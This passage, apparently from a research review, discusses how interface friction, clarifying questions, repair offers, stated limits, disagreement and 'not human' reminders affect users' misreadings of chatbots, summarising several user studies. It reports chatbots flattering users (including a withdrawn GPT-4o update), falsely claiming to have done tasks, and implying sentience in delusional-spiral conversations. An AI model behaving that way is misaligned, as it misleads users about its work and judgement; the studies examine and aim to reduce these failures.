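Some designers add friction, meaning a delay or an extra step before people can use the AI's advice. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, which they called cognitive forcing, on people making decisions about nutrition with an AI that sometimes gave wrong suggestions. In one version, people decided for themselves before they saw the suggestion. In others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. These versions reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

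People who think about a question before reading the reply have an expectation to compare it with, which is necessary for detecting errors in Sellen's account. All participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment, including those who saw plain advice, had to answer alone first, which the researchers acknowledge is itself a kind of cognitive forcing. The results therefore show only what a disclaimer or highlighting adds for people who have already thought about the question, and many chatbot users never do.

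Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. All three features also made people rate the advice as less helpful. A company that competes for users has little reason to adopt a design that people find slower and less useful, even where it prevents errors.

Friction also helps only with mistaken beliefs that users can correct by thinking more. The user who left her survey comments with the chatbot overnight could have sorted twenty of them herself first, which would have helped her judge a finished table. But she would not have learned from this that the chatbot had stopped working when its reply ended.

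Okamura and Yamada (2020) tried to avoid constant friction by interrupting people only when they relied too much on automation. Their participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes and could choose between its automatic inspection and their own. The automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather. When someone kept using it even though they would have done better themselves, the software showed a cue to reconsider, and such cues helped people adjust their trust. This is closer to a test of people who have misread a system, because the cue appeared only after their behaviour suggested that they had. The researchers inferred overreliance from people's choices, so they did not have to know what those people believed.

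Their method requires software that can estimate when the automation will do worse than the person. The drone's software could estimate this from the weather. A chat application seldom has a comparable signal for whether an answer is true, but it can check which functions it has. If a user pastes a link into a chat without web access, or asks for a reminder in an application that cannot set one, the software could show a notice at that moment. The 450 conversations that O'Brien and colleagues found contain many such requests. The logs cannot show whether users would believe the notice or the chatbot if the two disagreed.

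### Showing where the fault lies

Other interfaces try to show users which part of a reply to doubt. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. The software breaks the papers and the chatbot's answer into separate claims, then matches the answer's claims with evidence from the papers. It marks claims that the papers do not support and shows claims in the papers that the answer left out. With an ordinary citation, the reader would have to search the whole paper for the relevant passage.

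Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used this interface for one task and a version with ordinary citations for another. In each task, they questioned the chatbot about papers they did not know well and then edited a text that a language model had drafted.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
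| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but people kept about as much of the draft as before. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model less edited the text more, but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

More than half of the participants blamed a lack of time. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the system responded slowly. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Another did not believe everything was accurate but "figured it was close enough". These people were partly aware of the problem and still accepted the text, so they overrelied on the AI without clearly misreading it.

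The similarity score counts changed words, so a person who corrected one crucial false claim would score almost the same as one who corrected nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that participants became more cautious and edited about as much, but the score does not show whether they kept the right claims and removed the wrong ones. The researchers measured participants' trust before the tasks but did not select people who misread the model. They excluded 12 of the 38 participants, including some who rushed through without using the interface and some who couldn't engage with it because responses were slow.

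Software can also show users what it has stored about them. In *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described their day to a voice assistant, which was looking for a good time to suggest a walk. Afterwards the researchers showed them a diagram of the events, places and free periods the system had recorded, and a step-by-step view of how it had chosen its replies.

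Participants found errors they had missed while talking. One had told the assistant they started studying at 2 p.m., but the diagram listed them as free from 2 to 6. Another saw that the system had treated "office" and "workplace" as two places. The second view helped some participants find the cause of an error. One noticed that the assistant's internal instructions described the situation better than its replies did, so the information had reached the system and the failure came later.

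Most of these errors were in the system's picture of the user, but a user's misunderstanding of the system can contribute to them. One participant admitted to leaving out some regular plans because "I assumed that the AI knows my schedule." A display of the stored information can contradict that assumption, since the missing plans are not there. Unlike a chatbot's assurance that it understood, the display is evidence of what the system has recorded.

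The study had no comparison group, and the researchers asked participants to look for mistakes, so it cannot show how many people would notice them unprompted. Participants saw the diagrams only after the conversation, and five interview comments were requests for something similar during it. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues think managing such a diagram is impractical for everyday users and recommend that the assistant repeat its understanding in plain language and ask whether it is right. That would take less effort, but the restatement needs to come from the stored record. If the model composes it from the conversation alone, a user could confirm a plan that the software never saved.

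### A search engine beside the chatbot

Users can also look the answer up elsewhere. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was looking up more information online. These figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record the pages that 199 participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. The question page had a chatbot and a web search button, and participants could also use any other source. The page displayed the chatbot's answer, which was right for half of the questions.

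Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People were more likely to check when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but no more likely when the chatbot was wrong, so the wrong answers apparently gave them little sign that checking was needed. The chatbot's answers linked to its sources, but these made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

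Visits to ordinary websites did not predict whether people answered correctly. This is weak evidence about web search in general, because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. For each one, the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, but many sources support 2000, the chatbot's wrong answer. A user who searched could easily find a website with the same mistake and take it as confirmation. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment on medical questions, people who searched the web did become more accurate. Even so, according to Yazan and colleagues, participants with the AI did worse overall than those without it, though that comparison depends on how often the AI was wrong.

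Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with other AI tools as an alternative to web search. People who consulted such tools more often were more accurate on average, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted them more than usual. The difference may therefore be due to the kind of people who use several AI tools, so the result only weakly supports asking a second chatbot.

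The experiment by Yazan and colleagues offers some evidence on prior beliefs, because participants also reported how much they trusted chatbots for finding information. Those with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. They were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to message the chatbot. If they already had this trust before the experiment, the people who most needed an outside source were the least likely to consult one, even though the page had a search button.

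Another explanation is possible because participants rated their trust after the task, in which half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who opened websites had more chances to discover the errors and may have reported less trust as a result. Asking about trust before the first question would have helped separate the two explanations.

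## What the chatbot itself can say to expose the mismatch

Users who don't check other websites still read the chatbot's replies, so a correction there could reach them. But the correction has to address their specific mistake. For example, reminding users that a chatbot isn't human doesn't correct the belief that it works overnight.

| What the chatbot writes | What the user may be wrong about |
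|---|---|
| A clarifying question | Whether it has understood the request |
| An offer of repair after a breakdown | What it understood, and which requests it can handle |
| A plain statement of a limit | Its abilities, its memory, or what it has actually done |
| Disagreement | Whether its approval depends on merit |
| A reminder that it is not human | What kind of thing is answering |

### Clarifying questions

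A chatbot that asks "Should I sort the comments by theme or by department?" shows the user that the request was unclear. This could prevent some of the silent mismatches that Potts and Sudhof found, where the chatbot answers the wrong question.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect how people read the answer that follows. The 180 participants each used a simulated assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or finding an apartment. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement that stayed on the screen. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

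For example, a participant choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to install it themselves, the faulty recommendation matched that choice but had a two-week delivery time. Participants could catch the error by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements beside it.

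All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Requested a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
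| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The assistant's questions led people to accept more of its recommendations, but acceptance rose by about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so people did not get better at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because without questions the assistant chose between the possible preferences at random, and people had good reason to change some recommendations that met every requirement.

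The assistant's questions seem to have made people less careful mainly about the subjects the questions covered. Participants accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the assistant had asked about the part containing the error and 43% when it had not, which is close to the 39% in the group without questions. They also described the error less often when requesting changes (23%, compared with 37%).

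Zheng and colleagues suggest that part of a task feels settled once users have answered a question about it and seen their answer reflected in the recommendation. A user might then assume that the assistant has also checked the deadline, although it only asked who would install the lock. Alternatively, people may read a paragraph less closely when it already suits them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions always came with a personalised recommendation. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

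The study also suggests that vague suspicion seldom leads to a correction. At the end, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time, though people may misremember this once someone has pointed out the error. Those who said they had noticed the specific error still accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases. Those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it in 90%, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%).

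The decisions were hypothetical, and the errors were relatively easy to check. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a factual error that contradicted the supporting source. The researchers therefore used only broken requirements in the main experiment.

Users also learn little about the chatbot from a question about their preferences. In the overnight example, asking whether to sort by theme or by department would make the misreading worse, because it implies that the work is about to start. A more useful question would include the limit: "I can only sort these while I'm replying. Shall I start with the first fifty?" Zheng and colleagues propose instead that the assistant give its answer and then ask users to compare it with their requirements, but they have not tested this.

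### Repair offers after a breakdown

Chatbots could offer to clear up a misunderstanding before they ran on large language models. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studied the customer-service chatbots of its time, which matched each message to a request on a fixed list. The software calculated a confidence score for each possible match, and low scores for all of them indicated a breakdown.

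In one of the study's scripts, a bank customer wants to add their daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card. The researchers compared eight ways in which it could respond:

- act on its best guess without mentioning any doubt
- report that it did not understand and repeat its opening question
- ask the customer to confirm its best guess
- offer several likely requests to choose from
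- pass the customer to a human agent
- highlight the words that led to its guess
- list those words and ask the customer to confirm the guess
- highlight the words it did not recognise

The 203 participants, recruited online, read pairs of these conversations and chose the chatbot they preferred. Over 1,624 comparisons, they favoured being offered likely requests to choose from over every other response. Highlighting the unrecognised words came second. Some participants said that such explanations taught them how to phrase a request, and some valued a "none of the above" option as a way out. The human agent ranked last when the customer's second attempt succeeded but second when it failed.

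People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots were more likely than others to prefer the chatbot that acted on its guess without mentioning any doubt. The researchers think these users may have found lists and highlighted words too mechanical. If that is still true, users who treat a chatbot as a companion may be the least receptive to signs of how it works.

The ranking shows which responses people liked reading, but it can't show which would have helped them most, because the customer typed the same second message in every script, whatever the chatbot had offered.

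All but the first response also require the software to detect that it has failed. A chatbot built on a language model has no fixed list of requests, so it can misunderstand a message and still produce a fluent answer. Offering choices is still useful where the application can detect its own limits. If a user pastes a link into a chat without web access, the reply could offer to work from pasted text or a description of the page, which would suggest to the user that the chatbot can't open the link.

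In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people scripts in which a chatbot gave career advice based on a gender stereotype, invented a research reference, or got the time of a reservation wrong. The chatbot then gave a bare apology, a sympathetic one, or one that explained the error. People generally preferred the explanation, but they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference.

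In that case, an explanation could have corrected the most important misreading. The chatbot explained that it composed replies from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which is what someone who thinks it looks up references needs to know. But it then gave a genuine reference in the same message, and a reader could easily conclude that it had looked this one up.

In all three scripts, the user had already caught the error and the chatbot's second answer was right. The researchers left out flattery because they wanted errors that users could plausibly detect. Their results are therefore about people who have already noticed that something is wrong.

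### Plain statements of limits

A chatbot can contradict a user's misreading of what it can do by saying, for example, "I can't open links" or "I do no work between messages." This helps the user notice both the mismatch and its cause, whereas falsely claiming to have done the task hides both. Chatbots need no special design to say such things, so the main question is whether they do so reliably.

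Developers have published documents that describe how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version. Four of them relate to misreadings: do not lie, don't be sycophantic, express uncertainty, and state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

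The first two of these rules apply at what the document calls the user level, while the other two are only guidelines. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not let customisation or personalisation override anything above the guideline level. If the four rules kept their levels in that version, a personalised chatbot is allowed to express less doubt or ask fewer questions, but not to flatter the user.

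Anthropic sets high standards of honesty for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, people must be able to trust what AI systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world". What a chatbot says about itself includes claims to have set a reminder, read a page or reported a conversation to its maker.

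A rule against false claims can't prevent all of them, because a model doesn't automatically have information about the product it is running in. The same model may have web access in one application and none in another. The company that builds the application has to tell the model which functions are switched on, and update that information when they change.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations, each written to check one of 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rule. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe also report that honesty and transparency improved, although they expected some increase because the document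 had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and the model that did the grading also scored highest. The test has fewer than three conversations for each point, so its results for any single rule are rough. It uses simple everyday requests and doesn't yet cover longer conversations, although Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 behaved worse as conversations grew. An overall score also can't show how often a model states a limit when a user has assumed an ability it lacks. The 450 WildChat conversations in which users made that assumption would provide a more direct test of current products.

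Anthropic also publishes an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. Its stated purpose, according to hugobowne in *Claude's Constitution*, is to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

### Disagreement and its cost

People who take a chatbot's approval as a judgement on the merits need to know whether it would have told them if they were wrong. Its approval is more informative if it disagrees when it has reason to, though users may not like the disagreement.

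Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of a chatbot from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, by giving it different instructions:

- The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful.
- The baseline version had no additional instructions.
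- The mildly sycophantic version had instructions to look for reasons why the user might be right and to disagree only gently.
- The strongly sycophantic version had instructions to agree with and validate the user even at the expense of accuracy.

All four versions answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, so the instructions did not noticeably change the model's knowledge. The researchers then used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. In another test, they described the same personal conflict from each side and counted how often the chatbot told both people they were not at fault.

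| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Told both sides they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the versions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They also gave it lower ratings than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trust (3.73 vs. 4.26). Neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the baseline.

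The policy questions in these discussions have no agreed answers, so participants were not choosing between right and wrong ones. They also never saw how the chatbot had performed under pressure. The instructions changed both the chatbot's warmth and its readiness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. If they mostly disliked its manner, a developer could keep the disagreement and improve the wording.

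The objective version had little clear effect on what participants thought. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline. The disagreement may have given some people second thoughts, but the overall difference between versions was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

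In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average and those with the baseline added about 9, but the quality of the final emails, as scored by an AI grader, did not differ significantly.

People may approve of accuracy more when they can see its results. In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, the less sycophantic chatbot helped students far more than the other did, and they did not rate it significantly less helpful or reliable.

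The objective version also flattered users. When users said they really liked a piece of work, this version's feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 65% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 95% for the baseline. A chatbot that ignored the remark would score about 50%. Both versions also tended to give kinder feedback when users said they had written the work. People who want a fairer assessment can therefore leave out whose work it is and what they think of it.

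### Training on approval

Companies often train chatbots partly on people's ratings or comparisons of replies, which makes the kinds of reply people prefer more common. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that raters can prefer replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful. A company that trains on these ratings may therefore make its chatbot flatter people without intending to.

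In the experiment, the objective version was 22.3 percentage points more accurate under pressure than the baseline but scored 0.65 points lower for satisfaction. A developer who added the two together would choose the objective version only if they valued 10 percentage points of accuracy at more than about 0.29 points of satisfaction. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different tasks. A developer who counted only satisfaction would choose the baseline however large the difference in accuracy.

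OpenAI has run into this conflict. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI published its February 2025 Model Spec, it wanted future models to be more of a "firm sounding board" and less of a "sponge that doles out praise". Two months later it released an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update, and that such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

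GPT-5.4 was sycophantic less often than the older GPT-4o when Moore and colleagues replayed conversations from delusional spirals. But a smaller model from the same generation as GPT-5.4, the baseline in Naveed and Fain's study, still sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy had been public for more than a year by then.

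### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York requires companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal relationships, to remind users at least once every three hours that no human is writing the replies. The reminder must also state that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*. California passed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025, but it focuses more narrowly on minors. If a company knows a user is a minor, the law as passed requires a notice at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

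Supporters of these laws reason that people are less likely to become dependent on a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel anything for them. A reminder costs the company little and reaches users who would never read the chatbot's documentation. Some users also believe their chatbot is alive, including several whom Yang and colleagues interviewed.

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, dispute this reasoning in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. They point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots formed strong attachments despite knowing that their companions were not human, so a reminder would tell these users something they already knew.

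The two researchers also think reminders could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. Other users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person, so repeated reminders could distress them. Campos-Castillo worries most that an isolated person could develop suicidal thoughts after reading that their companion can't be reached in this reality. She cites the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

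The studies of attached users support the first claim, that knowing a chatbot isn't human does not prevent attachment. But they don't show what happens when a reminder appears during a conversation, since someone can know a fact and seldom think about it. The warnings about harm are predictions based on research into self-disclosure and loneliness. One person's final message can't show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts, but it is a serious reason to test reminders carefully. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts and call for research on how to word them and when to pause them.

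People outside such relationships also mostly seem to know what they are talking to. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants in their study of apologies to explain their views, about 66% stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness, and about 3% described them as human-like. These were online workers who mostly knew chatbots well, so the figures may not apply to children or to people in a spiral.

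The laws' wording matters because "not human" and "not sentient" are different claims. James, who bought a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, thought it was a living machine, so a notice that it was not human would not have contradicted his belief. New York's sentence about human emotion comes closer to addressing his mistake, but he could still have believed that it had feelings of another kind. A user who thinks that a company is holding a conscious being captive could also read a compulsory denial as further proof. A description of how the chatbot produces its replies, including its declarations of love, would be harder to reconcile with these beliefs.

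The chatbot's other messages can also outweigh the reminder, which appears only once every three hours. In the chat logs from delusional spirals, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in about a fifth of their messages. Stopping these claims would do more to correct the misreading than the reminder would, without interrupting anyone.

To find out whether reminders work, researchers would have to show them to a randomly chosen group of users and follow both that group and the remaining users over time. They would need to measure distress and attachment as well as beliefs about the chatbot, because a reminder could correct one user's false belief and only sadden another who already understood what the chatbot was.

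A prompt to take a break makes no claim about the chatbot, so it can't directly correct a misreading or upset users with a painful fact about their companion. It might still give them time to come across evidence elsewhere, such as the news stories in which James and Nicholls recognised themselves. But neither man found his story during a break suggested by a chatbot, and a user convinced that the work is urgent can dismiss the prompt. A timer for continuous use would also miss someone who returns to the same false belief for an hour every evening.
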